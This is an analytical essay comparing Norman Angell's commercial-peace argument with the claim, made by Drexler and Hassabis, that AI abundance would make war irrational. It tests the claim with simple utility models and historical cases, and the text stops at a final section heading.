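# Commercial peace theory and the claim that AI abundance will make war irrational

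## The argument from AI abundance and the older argument from trade

Commercial peace theory is the view that trade between states makes war less likely, since both would lose the trade if they fought. Norman Angell gave the idea its best-known form in *The Great Illusion* (1909), five years before the First World War. In recent years, some writers on artificial intelligence have made a similar argument, the abundance argument. They expect AI to create so much wealth that rival states will find cooperation more attractive than conflict. Nobody can yet observe an AI-rich world, so any test of the newer argument has to begin with the record of the older one and how the two differ.

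### Who makes the abundance argument

States have often fought over scarce resources such as land, food and oil. According to the argument from AI abundance, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, could multiply the supply of nearly everything by automating both production and research. A government that expects to become many times richer in peacetime would therefore have little to gain by taking a neighbour's share, and a great deal to lose from a war that might wreck its own.

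Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this case at a London conference of the effective altruism movement. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked his audience to imagine a thousandfold increase in resources. He argued that a party that tried to grab most of the total would then risk a conflict for a small extra benefit, and suggested that a quarrel over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd. He offered this more as a programme of work than as a prediction. Officials at the time would not seriously discuss such a future, and he wanted draft agreements ready for when events forced them to.

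Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, has brought a version of the argument to a much larger audience. He expects AI to bring a change ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast, as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for *TIME*, Billy Perrigo (2025) asked him what he meant by "radical abundance". Hassabis answered that if AI helps people master fusion power, build far better batteries and find new superconductors, energy will cost close to nothing. It would then be cheap to desalinate seawater, which would end water shortages, and to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. Cheap rockets would open the asteroids to mining, though he allowed decades for building the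 infrastructure. In today's world of limited resources, he said, "things ultimately become zero-sum", which he called "a major source of conflict".

These claims are more modest than they may sound. Hassabis described scarcity as one source of conflict among several, granted that people will probably still want power, and left that problem to politics. In a podcast the same year, he told Lex Fridman that abundance would remove one big cause of trouble but "won't solve all problems", because other human foibles would remain (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame* (Perrigo, 2025), a magazine profile, gives a bolder version, paraphrasing him as expecting conflicts over scarce resources to dissipate in a new era of peace. The profile also includes the objection that AGI might create abundance and still leave companies and states with every incentive to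 amass resources and compete with their rivals.

When Perrigo asked why DeepMind's technology now goes to armed forces despite an earlier pledge, Hassabis replied that the world had become "a much more dangerous place". That answer is compatible with his forecast, which concerns a later period. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an interview in which he still put the golden age 10 to 15 years away, after a turbulent transition. Abundance may do little to pacify states that are still racing towards it, even if it would pacify those that already have it.

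### Zero-sum games and Pareto improvements

Two sisters sharing a cake are in a zero-sum situation, because every extra slice for one is a slice less for the other. In a positive-sum situation, the parties can gain together, as when two neighbours lend each other a ladder and a drill and both get their repairs done.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It need not be fair. If an aunt gives one nephew a million pounds and the other ten, she has made a Pareto improvement, but the second nephew may still be angry. He cares about absolute gains if he thinks only of his ten pounds, and about relative gains if he minds the gap. Much of the dispute over trade and peace is about which kind of gain states care about. Drexler's word "Paretotopia" refers to futures within reach that a wide range of actors would strongly prefer to the present,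 so it covers improvements that are very large and very widely shared.

Hassabis speaks of a world that is no longer zero-sum, at least in resources. Perrigo pointed out to him that land is finite and that somebody will own the asteroid mines. In the written version of his talk, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that sharing out any given total remains a zero-sum game, however large the total. He claims only that the parties have less reason to fight over their shares when even a modest share would make them enormously richer than they are now. His version of the argument is easier to defend than Hassabis's because it does not require an end to scarcity.

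### The commercial peace and the capitalist peace

Commercial peace theory rests on two everyday economic ideas. One is opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing one course over another. A café owner who closes for a week to fight her baker in court pays a lawyer and also loses a week of sales, which is her opportunity cost. A state at war spends money on soldiers and weapons, and its opportunity cost is the trade, investment and growth it would have had in peace.

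The other idea is interdependence. The café and the bakery are interdependent if both would lose when the deliveries stop, because the café would lose its bread and the baker would lose a buyer. Their losses may be unequal. A baker with fifty other customers would suffer far less than a café with no other baker, and he may be tempted to exploit that. According to the theory, the more two countries would lose by ending their trade, the harder each will try to settle a quarrel without fighting. Pairs of countries that trade more should therefore fight less, other things equal.

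The capitalist peace is a wider theory, in which development, free markets and integrated capital markets reduce war with or without much trade. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) argued that economic development, free markets and similar interests between states are all associated with fewer military disputes and wars. Scholars widely accept that democracies seldom fight one another, and many credit democracy itself. Gartzke argued that the capitalist peace accounts for the effect that standard statistical tests attribute to the type of government.

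Commercial peace theory gives no reason to expect peace between two rich market economies that have similar aims abroad but almost no trade with each other. Capitalist peace theory does, because prosperity and markets can change what governments want and how much a crisis would harm them, regardless of whom their countries trade with.

The abundance argument is closer to capitalist peace theory, although people usually compare it with commercial peace theory. Drexler and Hassabis base their hopes for peace on how rich states will be, and neither gives much weight to trade between them. Machines that can make almost anything might let a country produce much of what it now imports. Wealth would then rise while interdependence fell, and the two theories would predict opposite outcomes.

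### Dyads and militarized disputes

Researchers who test these theories with statistics usually study dyads, which are pairs of states. A world of 200 states contains 19,900 pairs. Most researchers record, for each pair in each year, whether the two states had a militarized dispute.

Most of these disputes are much smaller than wars. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2014, records cases in which one state explicitly threatened, displayed or used military force against another's government, forces, property or territory. An angry protest alone does not count. Some disputes escalate to war, and a series of smaller clashes can add up to one.

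How disputes are counted affects what a finding means. A dispute with several states on each side contains several pairs of opponents, so the roughly 300 disputes from 1993 to 2001 break down into more than 500 pairwise disputes. The pairwise data for those years exclude pairs of states that were on opposite sides but never acted against each other. Threats and skirmishes also far outnumber wars, so a finding that trading partners have fewer militarized disputes is mostly evidence about low-level confrontations. It does not by itself show that trade would restrain two great powers close to war.

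### Unprofitable, unlikely, impossible

People who discuss wealth and war often confuse the claims that war is unprofitable, that it is unlikely, and that it is impossible. The confusion is old. When war broke out in the Balkans in 1912, Winston Churchill mocked those who had assured the public that the danger of war was an illusion, and newspapers announced that events had refuted Angell. In *Peace Theories and the Balkan War*, Angell (1912) replied to each claim separately. He argued that war was futile, that its likelihood depended on the wisdom or folly of the parties, and that it was certainly not impossible. He wrote that "it is not the likelihood of war which is the illusion, but its benefits".

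He was right to keep these claims apart, because none of them establishes the next. Divorcing couples sometimes fight over a house until legal fees have consumed most of its value, and such fights are common even though both sides lose money. To conclude that an unprofitable fight is unlikely, one also has to assume that the parties know the cost, care about it more than anything else they want, and can find a settlement and trust each other to keep it.

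An argument that war is unlikely does not prove it impossible. If the chance of war between two powers is one per cent a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one war in fifty years is about 40 per cent.

Whether AI abundance would make war irrational depends on what leaders want. A war can lose money for a country and still serve a leader who wants territory, prestige or to stay in office. An unprofitable war is irrational only for leaders whose aims are mainly economic, or whose other aims the war would also damage.

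Each claim also needs different evidence. Records of what conquerors spent and collected can help show whether war pays, while estimating how likely war is requires data on how often it occurs across many pairs of states. A single war between rich trading partners, such as the First World War, is enough to refute the claim that trade makes war impossible. It does not by itself refute the claim that trade makes war less likely, because unlikely wars can still happen.

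Drexler says that in a future of great abundance "fighting over something is worthless", meaning that there would be no profit in it. Hassabis expects one major source of conflict to shrink, which would make war less likely. Neither asserts that war will become impossible.

### The premises that the two arguments share

The old argument and the new one involve different kinds of wealth, but both depend on the same four premises:

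1. Fighting forfeits wealth that peace would have brought.
2. Seizing another country's wealth pays badly.
3. Leaders want absolute gains, and do not much mind if a rival gains more.
4. Leaders see all this, and see it in time.

War most obviously destroys wealth that comes from trade, because ships stop sailing and customers disappear. The loss is less obvious with AI, because a state made rich by its own data centres and robots could keep benefiting from them during a war, unless the enemy can destroy them or cut off the parts and energy they need. Evidence that helps show whether the prospect of such losses restrains governments includes statistical studies of trade and disputes, sudden swings in world prices, and the conduct of hostile trading partners since 2022.

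Both arguments hold that a conqueror would gain little by seizing wealth, but for different reasons. Angell thought that confiscating property would destroy the credit on which modern wealth depends, so the conqueror would lose what he had seized. Drexler argues that the seized wealth would add little to the welfare of a state already rich beyond present experience. Accounts of past occupations can be used to test Angell's reasoning quite directly, but they provide much less evidence about Drexler's because no occupying power has ever been that rich.

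Of the four premises, the one about absolute gains looks the most open to objection. The written *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that the value people place on status can limit cooperation, and that the value they place on power over others "remains problematic". Even a government without envy might worry about a rival that grows faster, because wealth buys weapons. Drexler answers that defences can be made strong enough that one side's wealth does not threaten the other, but he does not make the full case for this in the article. Laboratory games and surveys can show whether people will accept a bargain that enriches a rival more than themselves, but students playing for small sums may choose differently from heads of government.

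Angell held that "not the facts, but men's belief about facts, shapes their conduct", and wrote his book to change that belief. Drexler similarly argues that the prospect of abundance can change incentives only if decision-makers understand it beforehand. His task is harder than Angell's because ministers today have to act on a forecast, while those in 1909 could look up the trade figures. Case histories, which draw on letters and cabinet papers, are the best guide to what past leaders expected to lose in a war and how much that expectation influenced their decisions.

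Even if all four premises were true, two states could still go to war. Each might prefer a peaceful bargain but have no way to ensure that the other would honour it after growing stronger.

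## How far a larger total reduces the gain from taking more

Drexler's case for restraint rests on a small model in which two actors, A and B, divide a stock of resources. The model leaves out armies, alliances and history, but its arithmetic is easy to check. The result depends less on the size of the total than Drexler's summaries suggest, and a good deal on whether an actor who tries to take too much would lose all access to the new wealth.

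### Three totals

In the written version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the total is fixed at 1, so the game is zero-sum. If A and B each hold 0.5 and A raises its holding to 0.9, B is left with 0.1.

Economists use utility to mean a number that represents how much someone values an outcome. Under linear utility, each extra unit is worth as much as the last. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler prefers the logarithm for large sums because an extra thousand dollars usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one. With natural logarithms, if A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, A gains 0.59 and B loses 1.61. Their interests remain directly opposed, even though B loses more than A gains.

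If the total rises by half, to 1.5, both sides can gain, and neither ends up poorer as long as A gets between a third and two thirds. But if A takes 90%, B ends up with 0.15, down from 0.5. At the 3.5% a year that Drexler gives as typical world growth, the total takes about twelve years to rise this much.

A thousandfold rise would take about two centuries at the same rate, but Drexler asks what happens if decision-makers can foresee it within the span of a single decision. If A takes 90% of 1,000, B receives 100, which is 200 times its present holding. In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler pointed out that B's preference between two greedy outcomes reverses as the total grows. With a total of 1.5, B does better if A takes all the growth, which leaves B with 0.5, than if A takes 90% of everything, which leaves B with 0.15. B would much prefer the 90% split once the total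 reaches 1,000, because B would still have only 0.5 if A took all the growth.

Growth on this scale clearly makes greed less harmful to B. Whether it makes greed less attractive to A is a separate matter. Drexler presents his cases as diagrams without working out the sums, but they are easy to supply:

| Total | Even split | 90/10 split | What A gains by having 90% instead of 50%, linear utility | The same, logarithmic utility |
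|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 each | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 each | 1.35 and 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 1,000 | 500 each | 900 and 100 | 400 | 0.59 |

If the total grows a thousandfold, the gain from taking 90% instead of 50% does not shrink under either linear or logarithmic utility. It grows a thousandfold under linear utility and stays the same under logarithmic utility, where it depends only on the ratio between the two amounts, which is 1.8 whatever the total.

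### The view from today

Drexler acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote to the written version. He compares a person who receives $100,000 a year and might receive $200,000 with the same person choosing between $100 million and $200 million. Plain logarithmic utility gives both doublings the same value, but Drexler argues that most people would want to double their present income far more than they would want to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person judges it, and that his argument needs decision-makers who face "in effect a single-step decision" about a very large expansion.

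One way to measure this is to divide A's gain from an even split by its gain from a 90% share. If A starts with 0.5 and the total grows to 1,000, an even split raises A's logarithmic utility by 6.91 and a 90% share raises it by 7.50, so A gets 92% of the larger gain without taking more than half. With a total of 1.5 it would get only 41%, and with a fixed total nothing. Under linear utility, an even split of 1,000 would give A 56% of the larger gain, since it would gain 499.5 units instead of 899.5.

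This difference is real, but it is a difference in proportions. A shopper may cross town to save £10 on a kettle but not on a car, although the £10 would buy the same things either way. Someone who reasons like the shopper will find the larger share less tempting as the total grows, while someone who simply adds up utilities will not.

Drexler restated the conditions in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He writes that the marginal utility of a greater share diminishes while the shared interest in the expansion grows, given logarithmic utility, greatly expanded gains and one large move instead of many small ones. He is right that the shared interest grows. But under logarithmic utility, the value of a greater share stays the same and shrinks only relative to that interest. For the value itself to fall, utility must flatten faster than it does in his diagrams. If A's utility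 were minus one divided by its holding, for instance, the gain from having 90% instead of 50% would fall from 0.89 at a total of 1 to 0.0009 at a total of 1,000.

### When an attempt to take more is worth the risk

Drexler's warning that a greedy party risks conflict is much better placed to survive the arithmetic.

Suppose that A can accept a sure 50% or try for 90%, and that a failed attempt leaves it with 10%. Call the total T and the chance of success p. If A weighs each outcome by its probability, the attempt is worth making only when

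p × ln(0.9T) + (1 − p) × ln(0.1T) > ln(0.5T).

T cancels out, leaving p > ln 5 / ln 9, so A needs a chance of success above about 73%. Under linear utility, it needs more than 50%. Neither threshold depends on T, so increasing the total from 1 to 1,000 does not restrain A.

If a failed attempt forfeits the expansion, A is left with today's 0.5. With a total of 1,000 and logarithmic utility, A then needs a chance of success above ln 1,000 / ln 1,800, or about 92%, to justify the attempt. Under linear utility it needs about 56%. The restraint therefore comes from the danger of losing access to the wealth, not from its size alone. When access is at stake, a larger total does strengthen the restraint. If the total were going to rise only to 1.5, A would need just 41% under logarithmic utility. With a total of 1,000 and the same utility, A would need about 88% if a failed attempt were equally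 likely to leave it with 10% of the expanded total or with today's 0.5.

The argument then depends heavily on whether conflict would forfeit the expansion. It might, if the fighting destroyed chip factories and power stations, or if the wealth depended on work that rivals can only do together. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could each do better with a smaller share of a vast total than by winning a competition, but they limit the claim to cases in which cooperation is what leads to abundance. If rivalry would hold the total down to 20 and cooperation would raise it to 1,000, even a state certain to win the rivalry and keep all 20 would do better with 3% of the larger total, which is 30. This version of the argument works without logarithmic utility, but it requires a large gap between the two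 totals. A state that expects its own laboratories to produce the expansion with or without its rival has no reason to believe in that gap.

A government would also find it hard to be sure that its chance of success was 92%. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that no actor can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, since nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, what rivals have developed in secret or how a conflict between AI systems would go. If he is right, few governments could honestly put their chances that high. But a government with a long lead, which would be the most able to try to take more, might disagree.

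The result also depends on the thousandfold rise being a "single step". Such a rise is roughly ten doublings. If A looks only one doubling ahead, and would lose only that doubling in a failed attempt, the chance of success it needs drops from 92% to about 54%. The risk of loss restrains A much less when the gains come gradually and A risks only one of them at a time. Drexler concedes the general point that a series of incremental decisions is not the same as one decision about a transformation.

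A small offer can still leave A with a reason to try to take more. If B's side offers A 10% of the expanded total instead of half, and failure would still leave A with 0.5, then A with logarithmic utility needs about a 71% chance of success to prefer the attempt. An offer of 1% lowers that threshold to 40%, even though it would make A twenty times richer than it is today. With linear utility, the thresholds are 11% and 1%. Drexler recommends that each party aim for an outcome that looks at least reasonably fair to the others, and the model gives a self-interested reason to do so.

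### Wants that growth can and cannot satisfy

So far A has wanted only resources, and always more of them. Drexler adds that people can get enough of some things, which ought to strengthen his case. The economist John Maynard Keynes had made a similar point in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only if meeting the need makes them superior to others. He thought that growth might soon meet the absolute needs, but that the relative ones "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of living.

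If all A's wants were of the absolute kind and 50 units met them, then 100, 500 and 900 units would be equally good. A would gain nothing from taking 90% of 1,000, so even the slightest loss from fighting would be enough to deter it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe how a very rich world could satisfy such wants with a small share of its output. They imagine spending 5% of world output to guarantee everybody $40,000 a year, and estimate that output would have to grow 50 to 75 times, or by about six doublings, to make that possible. They are arguing for generosity towards people and causes with little power, but their figures are also a reason to think that many claims could be met in full without a fight.

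However, an actor that has met its satiable wants still has most of its resources left. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that most of a vast fortune would go to whichever wants fade most slowly. These could be altruistic, or they could be wishes for ever more years of bliss, for galaxies to own as collector's items, or for larger works of art in space than a rival has. Forethought notes that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, some 6% of what their wealth might earn, so they have not yet run out of private uses for money. The essay is about altruism rather than war, and rich individuals may be a poor guide to states. Still, it gives a reason to take seriously the figures for an actor whose remaining wants are linear, which needs a 56% chance of success where a logarithmic one would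 need 92%.

Non-rival goods are more promising. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it leaves as much for everybody else, as with a drug formula or a computer program. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 units are non-rival, so A and B can both use them in full, and only the other 400 are divided. An even split then gives each the use of 800 units, while a 90% share of the divisible part gives A 960. The gain from greed falls from 0.59 to 0.18 in logarithmic utility. Drexler expects information goods and services to grow in importance, which would tend to reduce this gain. But the benefit depends on the owners' willingness to share, and a state can keep a formula secret even when it would lose nothing by sharing it.

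The value of positional goods lies in having more, or ranking higher, than somebody else, so growth cannot supply more of them to everybody. Drexler thinks that a vast increase in absolute wealth can offset a concern for status to some degree, and the model supports this. Suppose that A cares equally about its own holding and about the ratio of its holding to B's, both on a logarithmic scale, and that failure returns both sides to 0.5. With a total of 1,000, A needs about a 71% chance of success to justify trying for 90% of the total, down from 92% when it cared about wealth alone. If it gives the ratio three times as much weight, it needs 49%. An actor that cares only about its lead gains nothing from abundance, and in this example would try for 90% however small its chance of success.

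Bostrom and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful than Drexler about the desire for power over others, which he leaves unresolved. They suggest that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give power over one life on average, so the preference suggests that power, like money, is worth less as one gets more of it. This is plausible for ordinary people, but it is weaker support for hopes about the few who compete to rule countries. Even for them, growth would not increase the supply of power over others, since one party's control over another cannot be multiplied a thousandfold and shared out.

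Power also matters in practice, because A has nine times as much as B and might use it to take the 100 units that the model assumes B can keep. Drexler writes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that radical abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". He wants strong defences and ways for rivals to verify that nobody is preparing to strike. Without such safeguards, B could reasonably refuse a bargain that would make it 200 times richer, because the bargain might also shift power towards A.

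### The assumptions behind the argument

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey published on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, groups Drexler's proposal with others that rely on abundance to align incentives. It lists four assumptions that they share:

- Power stays distributed widely enough that no single actor can impose an outcome on the rest.
- Actors get less from each additional unit of wealth, and care more about absolute gains than about their position relative to others.
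- Defence has the advantage, so that attacking those who cooperate is not a winning move.
- Forecasts of enormous growth are credible enough to affect decisions now.

The assumptions about power and defence concern A's chance of success. An actor that could overpower everybody else might have a 95% chance of taking 90%, and trying would then be the better choice in the model, even with logarithmic utility and the whole expansion at stake. Good defences would keep that chance low. The survey also assumes that AI will make bargaining easier, with software agents that find partners, establish facts, negotiate and help enforce the terms. These agents would make it more likely that somebody offers A an acceptable deal in time, but they would not change what A gains from a larger share.

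The prospect of a larger total restrains A only to the extent that A expects it to arrive. Suppose A sees a 5% chance of the thousandfold expansion and otherwise expects the total to stay at 1. Success would bring it 90% of whatever there is, and failure would leave it with 0.5. With logarithmic utility, A then needs only about a 37% chance of success to justify trying to take more, compared with 92% if it were certain of the expansion. Sceptical officials would therefore feel little of the restraint that Drexler describes, even if he were right about the growth.

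Some disputes would remain even if all four assumptions held. The survey gives the example of two groups claiming the same holy site, which no amount of production can duplicate. The standard answer is a lottery, but its supporters have not explained who would run it and make the loser accept the result. The survey also criticises the heads of AI companies, including Hassabis, for describing cured diseases and cheap energy without addressing such questions of position and power.

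The survey's most serious concern is timing. Drexler compares the world before the expansion with the world after it, but his model leaves out the period in between. The survey asks what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives, while AI is advancing quickly and the means of coordination are still incomplete. It suggests that this may be the most dangerous phase.

The worry is stronger because the prospect of abundance can make the losses from an early war look small relative to the possible gain. Suppose that an early struggle will settle who gets 90% of the later total, and that fighting now would destroy half of A's present holding, or 0.25 units, but leave the expansion intact. If the total stayed at 1, that loss would cancel more than half of the 0.4 that A hoped to gain. If the total grew to 1,000, A would risk the same 0.25 for an extra 400. If defeat would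 still leave A with 10% of the later total, the chance of success it needs to justify fighting is then practically the same as if the war destroyed nothing, about 73% under logarithmic utility and 50% under linear utility.

Drexler relies on plans drawn up in advance, which he thinks would make cooperation feasible even if governments turned to it late. They would still have to do so before any of them concluded that it should secure its share now.

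## What Norman Angell argued, and how the AI argument compares

Drexler asks governments not to fight because of what they would lose. Writers on trade had been making that appeal for more than 150 years when the First World War began, and Norman Angell gave it its most detailed economic form. He argued that a victorious army could bring home little. Many people remember him instead for predicting that war had become impossible, though he repeatedly denied saying so. His argument depends on a kind of wealth quite unlike the kind Drexler expects from AI.

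### Earlier versions, from Montesquieu to Bloch

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu wrote that commerce naturally leads to peace because two countries that trade come to need each other. One has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He also argued, in a point closer to Angell's, that princes gained less by plundering merchants once bills of exchange (written orders to pay a sum of money somewhere else) let persecuted merchants move their fortunes out of a prince's reach.

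Richard Cobden, who led the campaign against Britain's tariffs on imported grain in the 1840s, thought that free trade would remove the motive for large empires and for the armies and navies that went with them. People who can buy and sell in a country have less reason to rule it. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that commerce was "rapidly rendering war obsolete" because it gave more people within each country, such as merchants with customers abroad, a personal interest in opposing war.

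Jan Bloch, a railway owner and banker from Russian Poland, made an argument that relied much less on trade. His six-volume study, published in Russian in 1898, predicted what would happen on the battlefield and in the cities behind it, as Farrugia (2013) recounts in *Failure of Imagination*. Bloch calculated that a modern rifle bullet would hit anything in its path for 660 yards. He expected attacking troops to suffer such heavy losses that they would stop attacking, and the war would become a stalemate that drained both sides. He doubted that the people of Paris or Berlin would tolerate stagnant industry and doubled food prices for long.

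Bloch's argument rests on the cost of fighting, while Angell's rests on the worthlessness of what the victor wins. A general might accept either argument without the other. Angell seems not to have read Bloch, and Alfred Fried, the founder of the German Peace Society, criticized him in 1910 for giving too little attention to such predecessors. Readers misunderstood both men as saying that war had become impossible. Bloch's English publishers had forced the title *Is War Now Impossible?* on him, and many people thought his answer was yes.

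### Why looting the Bank of England would not pay

Angell was a journalist who ran the Paris edition of the *Daily Mail*. In 1909 he paid to publish a pamphlet, *Europe's Optical Illusion*, and a year later he expanded it into *The Great Illusion*. According to McMaster University's *Sir Norman Angell, a Lifelong Proponent of Peace*, the book sold two million copies in 25 translations.

Angell set out to refute the belief that a nation's prosperity depends on its military strength, and that a strong nation can become richer by taking what a weaker one has. He thought almost everybody in European politics shared this belief. He granted that it had once been true, as when the Romans took slaves and the Norman chiefs divided up the land of England. He argued that the division of labour and faster communication had since changed this, mostly in the previous forty years. He wrote that England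 would presumably have gained if it could have killed all foreigners by magic in the time of the Danes, but that half its own people would starve if it did so now.

A miner can spend his life digging coal only if he expects a farmer to keep sending wheat, and the farmer needs the same confidence in the miner. Angell used the word "credit" for this expectation when it extends across a whole economy. By 1910 it also extended across national borders. For example, a recent banking crisis in New York had pushed the Bank of England's interest rate up to 7%, and London had drawn gold from seventeen other countries to meet the demand.

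An angry newspaper reader had imagined German soldiers emptying the Bank's cellars. Angell worked out what would follow:

1. The other English banks keep their reserves at the Bank of England, so depositors rush to withdraw their money everywhere and all the banks stop paying.
2. London settles bills for much of the world. Foreigners who hold bills payable in London cannot collect, and the bills become worthless.
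3. Interest rates soar in other financial centres, and the prices of stocks of all kinds fall.
4. German trade has expanded on credit from London, so German firms and banks fail too. The German general finds that his own balance at home has vanished.
5. German financiers press their government to end the panic, which it can do only by promising to respect private property, and bank reserves above all.

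The soldiers would each have a few gold sovereigns. 1914-1918-online's *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015), an encyclopedia entry by his biographer Martin Ceadel, says Angell put Germany's loss at a thousand times its gain. The figure is rhetorical, but the argument requires only that the loss exceed the gain.

By the time a German army reached the City of London, the two countries would have been at war for weeks or months, and most of the trade and lending between them would already have stopped. Much of the loss in Angell's story would therefore come from starting the war, whether or not the army looted anything. This makes war look more expensive, but it also means that a general in the cellars has less left to lose by taking the gold.

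Angell applied the same reasoning to a British victory in which Britain annexes Hamburg and confiscates its property. Income from the public property had paid the interest on government bonds, so the bonds lose nearly all their value. Banks and insurers that hold them become insolvent, and some of those banks owe money in London. Britain then tries to borrow to repair the port, but lenders who have just seen one set of titles made worthless will lend only at ruinous rates. Nobody will buy the confiscated property either, and the government eventually has to return it to its original owners.

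An accountant Angell knew suggested that the Germans could make the British work "under the rifle and lash" and keep the profits. Angell replied that railways earn their dividends from people who travel, and music halls from people who go out in the evening, so a conqueror who reduced the population to a slave's diet would lose the profits he came for.

Angell expected economists to object that the conquerors could spend the money instead. He answered that they might not buy the same things. A German manufacturer who had been selling film projectors to a suburb of Glasgow could lose that business if newly rich Germans preferred champagne and cigars from abroad. This is the weakest step in the book. It explains how one manufacturer might lose, but not why Germany as a whole would, since Germans would still have the goods they bought. An occupier can also seize coal and steel without caring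 about dividends, and the accounts of real occupations are a better test of whether such seizures are profitable than a hypothetical example.

### Why annexation would not enrich the conqueror's citizens

A conqueror that left private property alone might still hope to gain by annexing a province. Germany had taken Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871, and a critic in the *Daily Mail* valued it at $330 million and said it yielded $40 million a year in taxes. Angell answered that the province paid the German treasury about $5.6 million, the same rate per head as Prussia, and that Germany had to pay to hold it. The people of Alsace still owned their farms and factories. Germany's total wealth had grown, he argued, but so had its population, so the average German was no richer. He compared this to London annexing the county of Hertford, which would not make Londoners rich.

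Annexation would not get rid of competitors either. If Germany annexed Holland, Dutch merchants would keep trading, but now inside Germany's customs frontier, where no tariff could protect German merchants from them.

Angell argued that military power did not make people prosperous. He pointed out that people in small states, such as the Dutch, Belgians and Scandinavians, lived as well as Germans and better than Russians, and he used bond prices to suggest that their wealth was also safer. A Belgian government bond paying 3 a year cost 96, while a German one paying the same cost 82, so investors accepted a return of 3.1% from Belgium but wanted 3.7% from Germany. The equivalent returns were 3.4% for Norway and 4.3% for Russia. Angell concluded that financiers knew an invader would have to leave private wealth alone.

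Angell thought Dutch property would survive a German conquest, though he considered Dutch independence far from assured if Germany seriously threatened it. Peacetime bond prices are weak evidence for his claim about property. They also depend on how much a government owes and what it spends on arms, as he partly acknowledged. Investors may also have expected nobody to invade Belgium, which Germany did four years after the book came out.

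In *The founding text of International Relations* (2010), Ceadel calls Angell's claim that control of territory brings no real benefit implausible, and inconsistent with his opposition to cuts in arms spending. If a country gains nothing by acquiring land, it should lose nothing by giving land up, and it would save the cost of defending it. Yet Angell said he would not reduce the British war budget "by a single sovereign" while the old beliefs lasted. 1914-1918-online attributes the pledge to his wish to please conservative backers and keep his distance from the peace movement.

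Angell gave a better defence in a letter to the *Spectator*, where he explained that his argument was aimed at the would-be conqueror. He wanted Germans to ask "Why should we go?" and had never told the English to let them come. He also greatly preferred English law and customs to German ones, and thought people were entitled to defend them. This largely clears him of inconsistency, but it also weakens his argument somewhat, because if the English had reasons beyond money for keeping their territory, the Germans might have had reasons beyond money for wanting it. Angell, however, did not believe that Germany intended to fight over law or literature.

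Angell later retreated from the economic claim as well. In 1910 he had written that Britain would suffer no material damage if it lost its colonies. By the late 1930s, according to the editor Jacob Heilbrunn in *The Case for Norman Angell*, he was warning that the British economy would be in danger if other countries claimed the empire's resources.

### Did he say that war was impossible?

Angell repeatedly denied that he had called war impossible. In 1912 he replied to Churchill that only the benefits of war were an illusion. He wrote in *The Great Illusion* that ignorance of the facts "makes war not only possible, but extremely likely". Wyne (2014), in *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion*, quotes a letter of March 1913 in which Angell said the same about a war between Britain and Germany. When the *New York Times* asserted in 1915 that events had refuted him, he answered within two days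 that he had never written any book to prove war impossible.

The best-known version of the misreading comes from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962), which Heilbrunn quotes. In Tuchman's account, Angell argued that the victor would suffer as much as the vanquished, that war had therefore become unprofitable, and that "therefore no nation would be so foolish as to start one". Tuchman added the last inference. Angell thought nations were foolish enough to start a war, and wrote the book for that reason.

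Still, the harsher reading has some basis in what Angell wrote. He claimed that "modern wealth requires no defence, because it cannot be confiscated". He also quoted, with evident approval, a French writer who held that financial ties were among the main reasons France and Germany did not go to war over Morocco. That claim is about the likelihood of war as well as its profitability. Near the end of the book, he wrote that the day for progress by force had passed.

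The most damaging statement attributed to Angell is a 1914 declaration that there would never be another war between European powers. Wyne takes it from Heilbrunn without saying where or in what context Angell said it, and it contradicts the letter of March 1913. Wyne also quotes Ceadel, who concludes that Angell conveyed his main idea in "such loose and alarmist language" that people misunderstood what the illusion was.

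Some of the confusion came from Angell's admirers. Heilbrunn reports that Lord Esher, who sat on the Committee of Imperial Defence and did more than anyone to promote the book among influential people, told senior officers that economic ties were making war more improbable every day. Angell thought these ties were making war increasingly foolish, but that it would become improbable only when enough people noticed. He does seem to have hoped that people were noticing. McMaster University describes him as caught off guard in the summer of 1914, when he hurriedly formed a Neutrality League whose supporters handed out half a million leaflets in two days.

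### Objections from soldiers and an economist

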